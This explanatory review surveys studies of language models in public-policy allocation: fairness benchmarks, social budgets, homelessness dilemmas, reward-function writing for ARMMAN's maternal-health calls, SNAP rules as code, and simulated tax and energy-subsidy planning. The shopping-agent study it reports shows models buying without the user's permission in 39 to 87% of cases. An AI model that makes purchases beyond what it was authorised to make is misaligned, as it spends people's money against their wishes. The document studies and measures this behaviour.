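The models behaved quite differently when they chose from a menu of four or five allocations. GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of the five problems tested, and Claude did so in more than 70% of its answers overall. Gemini and Llama almost never did. In another menu, the gap between the best-off and worst-off person ranged from 20 to 72 points. GPT-4o chose the smallest gap in 89% of its answers and Claude in 73%, while Gemini chose the largest in 93% and Llama in 73%. So GPT-4o and Claude could recognise an equal allocation as fair when offered one, although they seldom produced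 one themselves. A ministry may therefore get a different idea of fairness if it asks a model to rank three draft schemes than if it asks the same model to design one.

Hosseini and Khanna also told the models which criterion to satisfy. Averaged over four problems, Claude achieved the largest total in 95% of its answers when asked for it, but achieved equal outcomes in only 5% when asked for those. GPT-4o did best on equal outcomes, with 17%. Yet these problems are small. One has four goods and three people, and a short program could check all 256 possible allocations, including those where some goods go to nobody.

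Irrelevant details could change the answer. When Gemini had to reply in a fixed format, it gave the same allocation 99 times out of 100 on one problem. That allocation was envy-free, best for the worst-off and largest in total. After the researchers shuffled the order of the goods, Gemini gave that allocation 7 times.

The models maximised total welfare less often when the researchers asked for a "fair" allocation than when they asked for "the most desirable" allocation or just "an allocation". Together with the results of Cookson and colleagues, this suggests that the word "fair" moves these older models away from maximising total welfare, but not very far and in no consistent direction.

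### Newer models

Tests on newer models use different tasks, so they can't show directly whether the same tendencies persist. But they make it doubtful that language models in general equate fairness with total welfare. Han and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-5.6-Terra, found that models favored envy-free allocations more than people do, though each model was judging its own share.

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5, on 208 invented medical cases about patients with real rare diseases. In each case the model chose between two medically defensible actions that served different values, such as the patient's benefit and justice. All eleven put justice first. The researchers split justice into four meanings: helping those in greatest need, correcting disadvantage, sharing equally and maximising total benefit. The models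 overwhelmingly favoured equal sharing, even though the severity of a disease is often the strongest reason to treat patients differently.

The models' priorities also varied with who made the decision. The models leaned towards justice when a committee decided, towards the patient's benefit when clinicians did, and towards the patient's wishes when the patient did. The researchers identified the decision-maker from the text of each case, so committee cases may have differed in other ways too.

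The form of the task can reverse a bias. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave fourteen models requests for financial help and found that they favoured minorities when rating claimants one at a time, but disadvantaged some groups when ranking them side by side.

### Budgets and homelessness policy

Real policy questions rarely come with a table of values. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain ($390 billion) and Germany ($1.2 trillion). The prompt described each country's main problems and listed 72 budget lines in twelve areas. Each model produced six budgets per country, for a total of 48.

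The models proposed very different budgets. For Spain, Claude gave pensions and older people 25.6% of the budget and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%, a difference of about $69 billion. Some models' budgets also varied between runs, with DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranging from 7% to 24%. The country made little difference. GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed nearly the same budget for Spain and Germany, and only Claude changed its priorities much, putting pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany.

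All four were far from real spending, which the researchers estimated from data of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They suggest that the models follow public debate, where housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. The form itself offers another explanation. Pensions and older people had only 5 of the 72 lines, so someone who gave every line the same amount would spend 5/72 = 6.9% on them. The last column below does this calculation for five areas. (The model averages for pensions and housing are those for Spain.)

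| Area | Real spending, approx. (%) | Average of the four models (%) | Equal amount per line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45 | 15.3 | 6.9 |
| Health | 25–30 | 18.6 | 15.3 |
| Children and family | 8–10 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Employment | 5–6 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Housing | 1–3 | 8.7 | 9.7 |

In every area except children and family, the models' average is closer to the equal split than to real spending. The models may have been spreading money evenly across the form's lines, though this doesn't prove it. If so, a form with more pension lines might well have led them to allocate more to pensions.

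The comparison with real budgets has a flaw too. At the midpoint of each range, the researchers' figures for pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing add up to about 94% of spending. That leaves little for education, justice, the environment and the other areas the models also had to fund, so the task itself caused part of the shortfall in pensions.

A real budget is not a standard of fairness, because it reflects promises made to workers decades ago. A country starting afresh might spend less on pensions. But a finance minister inherits those promises, and cutting pensions by two thirds would break them.

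Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, compared models' choices with expert judgment instead. Their benchmark has 170 dilemmas facing a homelessness charity, each with four possible policies. Of these, 160 are set in Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend (Indiana) or Macau, and ten have no particular location. Six models chose a policy for each of the 160. The smallest model agreed less with the others, but any two of the other five made the same first choice in roughly 70 to 80% of cases. The models' full rankings differed more, although the reasons they wrote for their choices were similar.

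Two experts from each of three cities ranked the policies in ten local dilemmas. GPT-4.1's first choice matched the experts' in 50% of cases in Barcelona, 55% in Johannesburg and 50% in South Bend. Picking at random would give 25%. Each city's two experts agreed with each other in 50%, 50% and 20% of cases respectively, so the model was about as close to the experts as they were to one another. With only ten dilemmas per city, one different answer changes the agreement rate between two experts by ten percentage points. On the dilemmas without a location, GPT-4.1 agreed with the South Bend expert in 60% of cases and with the Johannesburg expert in 20%. The researchers wonder whether the difference arises because American sources dominate the training data, but say the experts' philosophies could also explain it.

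GPT-4.1 tended to favour policies that protect life and health, while the experts more often chose policies that build skills, independence and social ties. For people living in their cars in South Bend, for example, the model favoured a supervised car park and the expert preferred grants to help them move into rooms, though either choice could be defended as serving the most vulnerable.

In a simulation of Barcelona, the model's choices met homeless people's needs slightly better than the expert's did. This is weak evidence in the model's favour, because the simulation covered only three dilemmas and another language model, DeepSeek-R1, determined how each policy would change people's behaviour.

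### A written policy changes decisions, at a cost

When a goal is this vague, writing down what one wants should help. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) provides the clearest test, studying when an AI agent should buy something online without asking. Fifteen people read descriptions of possible purchases and said whether an agent acting for them should buy, ask first or not buy. The researchers turned each person's answers into a short written policy, with rules such as asking before buying anything that can't be returned, and added it to the prompts of sixteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

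The policy reduced unauthorised purchases for all sixteen models, with an average reduction of 35 percentage points. When the person had not allowed a purchase, the models bought anyway in 39 to 87% of cases without the policy and 11 to 48% with it.

Part of this improvement came from the models buying less in general. They asked for confirmation in 32% of cases instead of 4%, and the share of permitted purchases they failed to make rose from 15% to 36%. Similarly, a written policy for heating grants might stop payments to ineligible households but also delay or refuse more of the eligible ones. The worst model still made nearly half of the purchases it should have avoided.

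The test was also easy in one respect, because the researchers derived each policy from the person's answers to the same cases they then used to test the models. It therefore measures whether models follow a policy, but gives little evidence of whether a policy would cover situations its author had not considered.

Precise limits worked better than general hints. With the more permissive instructions, price had almost no effect on the models' purchases as long as it stayed below the shopper's stated maximum. They bought in only 0.4% of cases when the price was 20% above the maximum, but still bought in 89% of cases when the item was a poor match for the shopper's taste. A goal such as "keep bills affordable" may work less well than a rule that no household should spend more than 10% of its income on energy. However, energy burdens are harder to check than a price on a screen, and the experiment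 did not cover anything like them.

### Who writes the definition?

Exact wording helps in some cases, but whoever writes the prompt then has to decide what fairness means. EF1, which GPT-4o and Gemini handled best as a puzzle, ignores need, so a council that used it to share out free heaters could end up with the wrong policy even if the model followed its instructions perfectly. An allocation could score 100% while treating a pensioner in a freezing house the same as a well-paid couple.

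Removing the context makes such a mistake harder to notice. A prompt that contains only rows and columns doesn't show the model, or a councillor who reads it, that the rows are households and that one is a family with a newborn. The wording that worked best for two models is therefore a poor choice for a public document unless a plain-language version goes with it.

An exact definition also removes much of the reason for using a language model. Once the council has a formula and a table of values, it can run the Nash welfare algorithm, which always satisfies EF1. None of the three models did so reliably. Cookson and colleagues suggest using a language model to read what people write about the goods and flag likely mistakes in their valuations, or items that can replace each other, and then using an ordinary algorithm to compute the allocation. This is sensible, but the allocation would still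 depend partly on the model's judgment. If the model assigns a low value to a second heater for a family that already has one, that value can determine who gets the heater.

There is still a good case for writing the definition down. Councillors can debate and change a sentence in a prompt, then check whether the payments followed it. They can't do that if the meaning of "fair" is left to the model. But the person writing the prompt may be an analyst or contractor with no authority to decide who deserves help.

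People also differ too much for one person's rule to work for everyone. In the shopping study, a rule fitted to a person's own earlier answers predicted 55 to 93% of their other answers, while a rule fitted to everyone else's answers predicted 30 to 68%.

Even after someone picks a criterion, the council's €60 can go to different households depending on whether the prompt measures welfare by energy burden or by the money left after the bill. The councillors may never learn that anyone chose between these measures.

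## Can a model write the code that makes the decision?

If a model writes its measure as code, the councillors can at least see that it chose one. Suppose they ask for a formula that makes energy costs more equitable, and the model returns a line of code that ranks households by energy bill divided by income. An official can read the line, object that it overlooks families who keep their bills low by underheating their homes, and test it on last winter's applications before anyone receives a payment. An ordinary program then applies the same line to every household. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), which describes a system for turning legal provisions into Python code, lists similar advantages: lawyers can inspect the code, and developers can run unit tests, which check that a program gives the right result in a known case.

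Readable code can still fail to match the policy goal, and a mismatch is easier to notice in a rule than in an objective. A rule produces the decision directly, for example by paying every household whose income is below a limit. An objective only scores outcomes, and another program searches for the decisions that score highest. An official can therefore understand every symbol in an objective without knowing who will benefit.

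### Choosing which mothers to call

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers on low incomes. Some stop listening. Health workers can ring them, but there are far too few to ring everyone, so a program chooses whom to call. Mathematically, this is a restless multi-armed bandit problem. Each woman corresponds to one arm of a slot machine, and calling her corresponds to pulling it. "Restless" means that her behaviour can change even when nobody calls. She counts as engaged when she listens to a message for more than 30 seconds. A call helps most when it changes whether she listens, so a woman who would listen anyway is a poor choice.

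In real use, earlier programs of this kind reduced drops in engagement by about 30%. They valued every engaged woman equally. To favour a particular group, someone has to rewrite the reward function, the formula that awards points for each outcome. Behari and colleagues gave that job to Gemini Pro in 2024. Their system, the Decision-Language Model, works like this:

1. A person types a command. The prompt also lists what ARMMAN records about each woman, such as her age band, income bracket and who owns the phone, and explains how to write the formula in Python.
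2. Gemini Pro writes two candidate reward functions.
3. For each candidate, another program learns by trial and error which calls earn the most points within the budget.
4. The system simulates those calls and lists the share of all engagement that came from each group of women.
5. Gemini Pro reads the lists and picks the candidate that best fits the command. The winner goes into the next prompt as an example, and the process runs again.

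One command was "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." Let s be 1 if a woman is engaged and 0 if she isn't. The researchers' own translation was

reward = 0.1 × s + 2 × s × (1 if she is aged 51 to 60, otherwise 0).

In the published run, Gemini Pro's first candidate gave 7 points for an engaged woman over 30 and 3 for a younger one. The second gave 2.1 points for an engaged woman over 40 and 0.1 for anyone else. Women aged 51 to 60 accounted for 28.17% of engagement under the first candidate and 31.65% under the second, and Gemini Pro picked the second. The lists also showed differences that nobody had asked for. For example, women who had finished twelfth grade accounted for 37.1% of engagement under the first candidate and 40.2% under the second.

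### How close the model came to the hand-written objective

The researchers wrote a reward function by hand for each of 16 commands and used it to score the calls:

score = (R − R_random) / (R_hand − R_random).

Here R is the number of points the calls earn under the hand-written function, R_random is the number random calls earn, and R_hand is the number a program trained on that function earns. Random calls therefore score 0, and calls that earn as many points as the trained program score 1.

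| Reward function used to choose the calls | Average score |
|---|---|
| The old one, which values every woman equally | 0.57 |
| Gemini Pro's, without feedback from the simulation | 0.85 |
| Gemini Pro's, with feedback | 0.92 |

Feedback significantly improved the result for eight of the 16 commands, but it sometimes made the result worse. For the command to favour both the youngest and the oldest women, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.92.

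These results are good, but the prompt contained some of the answers. A worked example about women who are older and rich defined "older" as the age band 51 to 60 and used the weights 0.1 and 2. All 16 hand-written functions use the same two weights, and so does the winning candidate in the run above.

The hand-written functions are also open to dispute. The command was to focus slightly on the oldest women, but the researchers' version gives an engaged woman in her fifties 21 times the weight of anyone else. Suppose a call would raise an older woman's chance of listening next week by 5 percentage points and a younger woman's by 40. (These numbers are invented, and the comparison ignores later weeks.) The last row uses another formula that Gemini Pro wrote for this command, s + 0.2 × s for the oldest group and s for everyone else.

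| Reward function | Points gained by calling the older woman | Points gained by calling the younger woman |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 1 × 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Hand-written | 2.1 × 0.05 = 0.105 | 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.06 | 1 × 0.40 = 0.40 |

The hand-written function sends the call to the older woman, although the call would help the younger one eight times as much. A health worker who had asked for a slight focus might prefer Gemini Pro's formula, but the test treats the hand-written one as correct. Another command was to focus on the bottom 12.5% of incomes. The hand-written function favours women in the lowest earnings bracket and leaves out women with no income, whom ARMMAN records separately.

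A high score doesn't show that the model understood the command either. Gemini Pro misread "technically challenged", for example. On average, only about 6% of the features in its final formulas for that command also appeared in the hand-written function, yet the calls scored 0.92. The researchers suggest that the model may have found substitute features that correlate with the right ones. If so, the calls reached many of the intended women through other traits they shared, and might miss them in a district where that correlation doesn't hold.

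Gemini Pro also judged its own candidates. The simulation results gave it better evidence than the formula alone, and the final scores didn't depend on its judgment. But a model that has misread a command will also look for the wrong group in the results. Behari and colleagues expect health experts to monitor those results in any real use. So far, the method has only been tested on simulated samples of 48 women, with commands in English.

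### Commands with more than one aim

A charity may want to favour two groups at once, for example older women and women with low incomes. This goal can be read in two ways. A formula can multiply the two conditions, so that only women who are both older and poor earn extra points, or it can add them, so that either condition earns a bonus and women who meet both earn two. Even after someone chooses the formula, the charity can make only a limited number of calls, so each call to an older woman with a good income leaves one fewer for young women who are poor.

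*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that the Decision-Language Model handled such conflicts unpredictably. Sometimes it picked a candidate that strongly favoured one group. In many other cases it picked one that did worse for both groups than another available candidate.

In the alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, Gemini Pro still writes the code but no longer makes the final choice. It produces 20 candidates, four in each of five rounds. A separate component, the adjudicator, scores each candidate on every aim and combines the scores by a rule the user has selected: the largest total, the largest product (Nash welfare) or the largest minimum. Economists use the same rules for people's welfare. Suppose candidate A increases engagement by 12% among older women and 1% among poor women, while candidate B increases it by 6% and 5%. A has the larger total, 13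 to 11, but B has the larger product, 30 to 12, and the larger minimum, 5 to 1. A charity can announce its rule beforehand and defend it. However, the rule balances the aims in the command, so even the largest minimum doesn't protect the worst-off woman in either group.

The adjudicator can get its scores in two ways. In one version, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well a candidate serves each aim. In the other, the Decision-Language Model writes a separate reward function for each aim, and a simulation estimates how many points each candidate would earn under it. The simulated scores led to better choices, though both versions beat the original system. Both still depend on the model's interpretation of the aims. If it takes "low income" to mean low education, the simulation will measure education instead of income.

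Verma and colleagues prove that moderate errors in the scores do limited damage. If every score is between α and 1/α times its true value, where α is at most 1, the chosen candidate's combined score falls short of the best available by at most

1 − α².

With α = 0.9, the loss is at most 19%. This bound accounts for noise in the scores, but it doesn't help if all 20 candidates are bad.

The main tests simulated 2,100 women, of whom health workers could call 210 in each of twelve rounds. The women's features and their behaviour without calls came from ARMMAN's data, but the researchers generated the effects of calls artificially because there had been too few real calls to estimate them well. Eighteen commands asked the system to prioritise one or two groups defined by age, income or education. In some runs, the command also asked the system not to change how engagement was distributed across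 the features it didn't mention. The table shows the total change in engagement among the favoured groups, compared with the old reward function, and the size of the unintended shifts. The size of a shift depends on how much engagement moved between categories and how far.

| System | Gain for favoured groups (%) | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.8 | 0.30 |
| The same, asked to avoid side effects | −0.3 | 0.28 |
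| Social Choice Language Model | 13.1 | 0.32 |
| The same, asked to avoid side effects | 15.4 | 0.10 |

Adding the request to the older system's prompt wiped out the gain and barely reduced the side effects. When the adjudicator scored the same request as a separate aim, the unintended shift fell by two thirds. The favoured groups' gain also rose slightly, from 13.1 to 15.4, which is odd because extra aims normally compete with the first one. The standard errors are about 0.9 points, so this rise may be chance.

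### A smaller model for the same job

Charities can't always send sensitive data to a commercial model, and repeated simulation takes time. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, therefore trained Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, to write ARMMAN's reward functions without the loop of simulation and revision. To produce the training data, GPT-4o-mini compared the simulated results of 9,500 pairs of reward functions across 190 commands.

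The small model's calls earned between 5,531 and 5,905 points under the hand-written functions, depending on the training settings. The Decision-Language Model, now running on Gemini 2.0, earned 6,073. The small model's totals were 3 to 9% lower, but the gap would be larger on the earlier scale from 0 to 1, because these totals include whatever random calls would have earned. GPT-4o-mini also compared each system's results with those of a reference function. It chose the larger system's results over the reference in 25% of cases, and the small model's in 14 to 18%.

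One of the small model's formulas shows how reading the code can reveal mistakes. For the command "Prefer both young and elderly beneficiaries", the formula gives 3 points for the relevant age bands and adds 2 points for low education, which the command didn't mention. As printed, it also awards these bonuses whether or not a woman listens. A call can't change her age or schooling, so such bonuses would have no effect on who gets called. This may be only an error in the printed version, but a programmer at the charity could quickly spot the problem.

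### Turning benefit rules into code

A more established use of this idea is Rules as Code, in which governments publish an official version of a law or regulation that a computer can apply. New Zealand began a programme in 2018, and Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since that year. The French tax administration has written parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language that puts each line of code beside the legal text it implements. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), most such work is still at the pilot stage and concentrates on prescriptive rules, such as who qualifies for a benefit or how much tax someone owes.

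The Beeck Center at Georgetown University tested whether language models could speed up the work for the American programmes SNAP, which helps people on low incomes buy food, and Medicaid, which provides health insurance. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* documents the four experiments, which ran from June 2024 to February 2025. All used models that are now several generations old.

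In the first experiment, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o questions about eligibility. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers averaged about 4.2 for giving current information about the right state, but about 2.9 for completeness. When the researchers asked for all the conditions at once, completeness fell to 2. Wrong answers often had the same confident tone as right ones.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o summarised the rules using official manuals, some more than 1,300 pages long. Software selected passages that seemed relevant and added them to the prompt. Average accuracy was above 4 for every state, but completeness ranged from 1.7 to 3.2. When asked who could get SNAP in Georgia, GPT-4o gave the conditions as being aged 53 to 59, already receiving SNAP and volunteering for a work programme. It had apparently taken the conditions for one part of the scheme and applied them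 to the whole. A programmer who worked from that summary would exclude most of the people SNAP is meant to help.

In the third experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template with blanks for each rule, such as the income limit for a household of a given size. Without the manuals, it got none of the income and asset limits right in Georgia, Pennsylvania or Texas. With them, it got every category right except one in each state. The Georgia error arose because the researchers' document collection lacked the passage on how long an approval lasts, and GPT-4o gave a value anyway.

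The researchers asked for a working program only in the fourth experiment. The program had to determine whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. The researchers supplied a passage from the manual that contained everything necessary, and tried three kinds of prompt.

- With a short prompt, GPT-4o identified many of the relevant conditions, but the program was unstable. One rule for 16- and 17-year-olds depended on their school status, which the program never asked for, so it crashed.
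- With a long prompt that spelled out the stages of the work, the program ran and was partly correct. GPT-4o had written the thresholds directly into the logic, so after a change in policy somebody would have to find and edit each one.
- In the last version, GPT-4o summarised the policy, turned the summary into pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language) and turned that into Python. The summary required people aged 51 to 59 to register and left out the exemptions for those who are unfit for work or care for a child under six. The pseudocode made the opposite mistake and exempted all carers, whoever they cared for. The final program failed to run because it used "head of household" without defining it.

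The researchers had expected the step-by-step version to do better than it did. They judged all three programs by hand because they had no test cases from policy experts, and they couldn't always tell whether an error came from misreading the policy or from bad programming.

### Newer tests

Models have become far better at programming since then, so the crashes are now the least informative part of these results. Missing exemptions are reading mistakes, and recent evidence on how well models read rules is mixed. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), the best model, Claude Fable 5, answered 71.7% of questions about SNAP correctly. The test asks for advice, not code, but a model that gets more than a quarter of the answers wrong needs checking before it writes the rules. Vals AI found that how models used their tools mattered more than what they already knew, which fits the Georgetown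 result with and without manuals.

Tests that ask for code mostly cover other areas of law. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) had models translate tax rules and the facts of a case into a logic program, which then computed the answer. Without worked examples, smaller models solved only a handful of cases this way, while all the larger ones solved at least 10%. For OpenAI's o3, this method was the most successful of those tested. But the paper's strong results relied on statutes that people had already translated by hand. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which evaluators rated 60% of GPT-4's structured versions of legislation as equal to or better than manual ones, and the other 40% as worse. At that level, the output is useful as a first draft.

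Some newer systems divide up the translation to make it easier to check. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a model turned an article of the EU's data protection law into plain if-then rules and code, and legal experts corrected both. The code in *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) separately determines whether a regulation applies to a case, whether the case complies and what legal effect follows. A verifier also checks the generated code and sends it back for revision. This structure should help with exceptions, which GPT-4o lost in Georgia. But a verifier that shares the generator's misreading would approve the mistake, much as Gemini Pro could approve its own misreading of a command.

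Wrong code is less likely to pass a check against an outside record. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) uses such a check to test rules about which South Korean companies count as small or medium-sized. A new size limit may not apply in the year it enters into force. None of the 44 firms between the old limits and those of 2025 changed status in the reports for that financial year, which is evidence against a program that applies the new limits immediately. Keeping code up to date is a separate problem. The same paper cites research in which models updated the text of German statutes and got a single step exactly right only half the time.

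### Rules have known answers and goals do not

A detailed rule makes a program easy to test. Under the manual, a 55-year-old woman in Georgia who cares for a four-year-old is exempt from registering for work. A program that follows the faulty summary would require her to register, so this one case would expose the mistake. With a few hundred such cases, an agency can compare models, find which exemptions they miss, and repeat the test whenever the law or the model changes.

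Rules aren't always this clear. The program treats "unfit for work" as a yes-or-no input, and somebody still has to decide which to enter. Past decisions can also be wrong, so a program that matches them may repeat their errors. Still, two officials with the same manual will usually agree about the woman of 55, and if they don't, an appeal or a court can settle it.

Nobody can prepare such test cases for "make energy costs more equitable" without first deciding what the goal means. Han and colleagues note that no formal criterion of fairness is universally accepted. In the council's example, the middle household should receive €20 if the goal is equal shares, but €13.33 if the goal is to make the highest energy burden as low as possible. A program written for either goal could be free of bugs and would still fail a test written for the other.

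The council can test for weaker properties, for example that the poorer of two households with the same bill never gets less. This would catch a formula with a plus sign where there should be a minus. But all three ways of dividing the €60 would pass this test, and so would a formula that pays nobody.

The difference also limits what successes in other fields can show about policy. In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that goals in ordinary language will replace hand-written reward functions. Their main evidence comes from EUREKA, a system in which GPT-4 wrote reward functions for 29 simulated robot tasks and outperformed human experts on 83% of them. When a robot falls over, the system can discard that formula and try again, but a subsidy formula that helps the wrong households produces no such signal. Su and colleagues concede that different models, or one model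 with different prompts, may turn the same words into substantially different reward functions.

For a goal like this, the variation could be useful if a person chose between the formulas. The council could ask for several formulas based on different meanings of "equitable", run each on last winter's applications and show the councillors who would have gained or lost. The Decision-Language Model already produces lists of this kind, but Gemini Pro chooses between the formulas. Once the councillors have picked one, the model's work can be tested in the same way as a benefit rule, because each household then has a right answer.

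## Can a model set taxes and subsidies, and does a small model do as well as a large one?

A tax rate or a subsidy may need to change whenever prices or incomes do, whereas a benefit rule stays the same until somebody amends it. A language model could reset taxes and subsidies at regular intervals, and researchers have tested this in simulations. In most of them, the model receives a goal and some statistics, returns a few numbers, and receives new statistics for the next round once the simulated households have reacted.

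### Income tax in two simulated economies

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months. Language models played the households and decided each month how much to work and spend. Another model, a 2024 version of Alibaba's Qwen Turbo, set the tax rates for seven income brackets, and the revenue went back to the households in equal shares. The prompt for this model listed every household's income and wealth, the earlier tax rates, and recent figures for productivity and equality. Its goal was to build the society "that you consider best". In the published example, the tax rates started at the US federal rates of 10 to 37% and then rose to a range of 10 to 45%.

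The researchers scored each tax system by multiplying equality (roughly, one minus the Gini coefficient of wealth) by productivity (average wealth). A society with equality of 0.75 and average wealth of 90 scores 67.5, while one with 0.65 and 100 scores 65. The prompt gave the model the equality and productivity figures but didn't mention that they would be multiplied. The model therefore had to decide for itself what "best" meant, though the researchers judged its results by their own definition.

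They compared the model with the American rates, with no tax at all, and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001. For a given level of income, the formula sets the tax on an extra euro at

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

G is the value society places on an extra euro for people above that income, relative to an extra euro for the average person. The number a describes how quickly incomes thin out above that level. The elasticity e measures how strongly people's earnings respond when they keep more of each extra euro. If G = 0.2, a = 2 and e = 0.25, the rate is 0.8/1.3 = 62%. If people respond twice as strongly (e = 0.5), the rate falls to 0.8/1.8 = 44%.

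For the first 40 months the model had no clear advantage over the formula or the American rates, but then it scored higher than both. The result was similar with two other models in the same role, although the score dipped after month 100 when GPT-4o set the taxes. The formula may have been a weak baseline, though. Wang and colleagues describe Saez's approach as favouring higher rates for top earners, yet in their simulation it taxed low incomes at higher rates than high ones, and they attribute its later results to this. With a poor estimate of e, the formula gives poor rates, which a model that adjusts by trial and error can easily beat.

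In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) instead gave the model a precise goal, which was to maximise total welfare after dividing each worker's welfare by their pre-tax income. A given gain therefore counts three times as much for someone on $30,000 as for someone on $90,000. The simulation had 100 workers, whose earning power was based on American census data. Once per simulated tax year, the model received the spread of incomes and welfare, recent welfare scores and the best tax schedules so far. It could then change each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points.

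With the seven US tax brackets, the model's taxes raised welfare by 93% over the actual federal rates, while a schedule tuned in the spirit of Saez raised it by 114%. In their summary, the researchers claim gains over Saez's solutions, but the tuned schedule did better here and in a simpler test with three brackets. They found the tuned schedule by starting from the model's own and trying small changes. The resulting welfare was about a tenth higher, which measures how much improvement the model had missed but doesn't show which method would do better from scratch.

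The 93% figure may also partly reflect how well the taxes pleased invented characters. In this test, workers lost a fixed amount of welfare whenever the language model playing them judged the taxes unsatisfactory. One worker was an entrepreneur whose prompt included the words "higher taxes feel like a punishment for success". For a worker the researchers followed through the simulation, the planner's changes removed nearly all of the penalty for dissatisfaction. Characters with other opinions could have made different taxes look best.

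The main runs all used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so they can't show whether model size matters. In an appendix, Karten and colleagues tested other models. Llama reached 90.0% of the highest attainable welfare, GPT-3.5 Turbo 97.8% and GPT-4o 98.2%. Prompt wording could make a bigger difference. In a separate test, removing the instruction to settle on a schedule that had worked well cut the score from 84.9% to 63.0%.

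A planner of this kind need not be a language model. The AI Economist, published in 2022, learned tax rates by trial and error. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the AI Economist matched Saez's tax formula in an economy simple enough for the formula to be exact. In a more complicated economy, it did 8% better than the formula on total welfare and 12% better on equality times productivity. The survey adds that such rankings depend on how welfare is measured.

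The choice of goal also changes which taxes a capable planner picks. *Economic World Model* (2026) compared a language model that chose policies directly with one that first tested candidates in a simulator. When the goal was a larger economy, testing raised GDP by about 6%, and the model that tested its policies generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes. A government that cared mostly about inequality might have preferred the other model's choices.

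### A winter day in Budapest

EqGrid, Jadhav and More's simulation of energy costs, compares models of very different sizes on the same task. It covers a residential community in Budapest on one winter day.

The households are invented, but their size, income, heating and home efficiency follow published Hungarian figures from EU-SILC, the European Union's survey of income and living conditions. The survey also supplies two signs of energy poverty: falling behind on utility bills and being unable to keep the home warm. A language model writes a 24-hour activity profile for each household, and an ordinary program converts it into hourly energy use. Energy-poor households cut back on heating, as many real ones do.

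Each household has a battery, and some have solar panels. Every hour, trading programs trained by trial and error offer to buy or sell electricity on the households' behalf. When a buyer's and a seller's offers are compatible, the two households trade at the midpoint of their prices. Households buy whatever else they need from the utility and sell it any surplus, at its normal tariffs.

The language model that sets policy comes in every six hours. It receives a summary of the community, with no data on individual households:

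- the distribution of energy burdens and its Gini coefficient
- the shares of households with a high burden and in energy poverty
- the current tariffs.

The model is prompted to reduce inequality in energy poverty without raising the grid's net cost. It must also cap peak prices and keep the lowest trading price above what the utility pays for surplus solar power, so that selling to a neighbour stays worthwhile. The model outputs four numbers: a price ceiling, a price floor, a subsidy weight for households with below-median incomes, and a carbon allowance per household. The trading programs must then keep their offers between the floor and the ceiling, and the subsidy changes what low-income households gain from a trade.

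Jadhav and More chose the measure in advance, so the experiment tests only whether a model can pick good numbers for it and return them in the right format.

Energy burden still misses households that save money by leaving their heating off. Jadhav and More also track the 90th percentile of energy burden to guard against this, but these households wouldn't have the highest burdens either. The share of energy-poor households in the model's summary is more useful because it includes those who can't keep their homes warm.

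### The grid check

A set of trades can satisfy the price limits and still overload a line. Before any trade takes effect, a separate program calculates the flow of power through a standard test network with 33 connection points. It checks that every voltage stays within 5% of its normal value and that no line exceeds its capacity. If the trades fail either check, the program scales all of them down by the same factor. It finds the largest safe factor by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. If half the planned volume is safe, for example, it tries three quarters next.

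With this check in place, the simulation had no violations of the voltage and line limits, compared with 55 without it. But the check also reduced the planned flows in 128 cases, where a case is one connection point in one hour.

Jadhav and More call the version without the check "LLM-direct-control", which is a little misleading because, as they describe the experiment, the model sets prices and subsidies in both versions and the trading programs place the orders. The 55 violations without the check show that sensible-looking prices aren't enough to keep a grid safe. With the check, its design guarantees 0 violations, even with a terrible model. That guarantee is a good reason to build such a check, but it means the 0 isn't evidence about the model.

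### Better than a fixed rule?

Jadhav and More compared the model with no policy and with a fixed rule. The rule lowers the price ceiling when inequality rises, and sets the subsidy in proportion to the share of households behind on their bills. These are the averages over five seeds:

| Policy | Gini of energy burden | Average burden (%) | Low-income, high-cost households | Cost (€ per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
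| None | 0.351 | 24.7 | 14.8 | 148.0 |
| Fixed rule | 0.330 | 21.7 | 14.2 | 135.7 |
| Language model | 0.305 | 17.7 | 12.4 | 120.3 |

The fourth column counts households with below-median incomes that spend more than 10% of their income on energy. The model's policy cut the average burden by 28%, but only 2.4 of the 14.8 households left this group. Most of these households paid less but still spent more than 10% of their income on energy.

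Each seed fixes the households, so Jadhav and More could compare the policies on the same five populations. They treat a difference as significant only if two statistical tests and the 95% confidence interval all indicate that it is.

| Comparison | Average reduction | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini, model against no policy | 0.046 | 0.013 to 0.079 | Yes |
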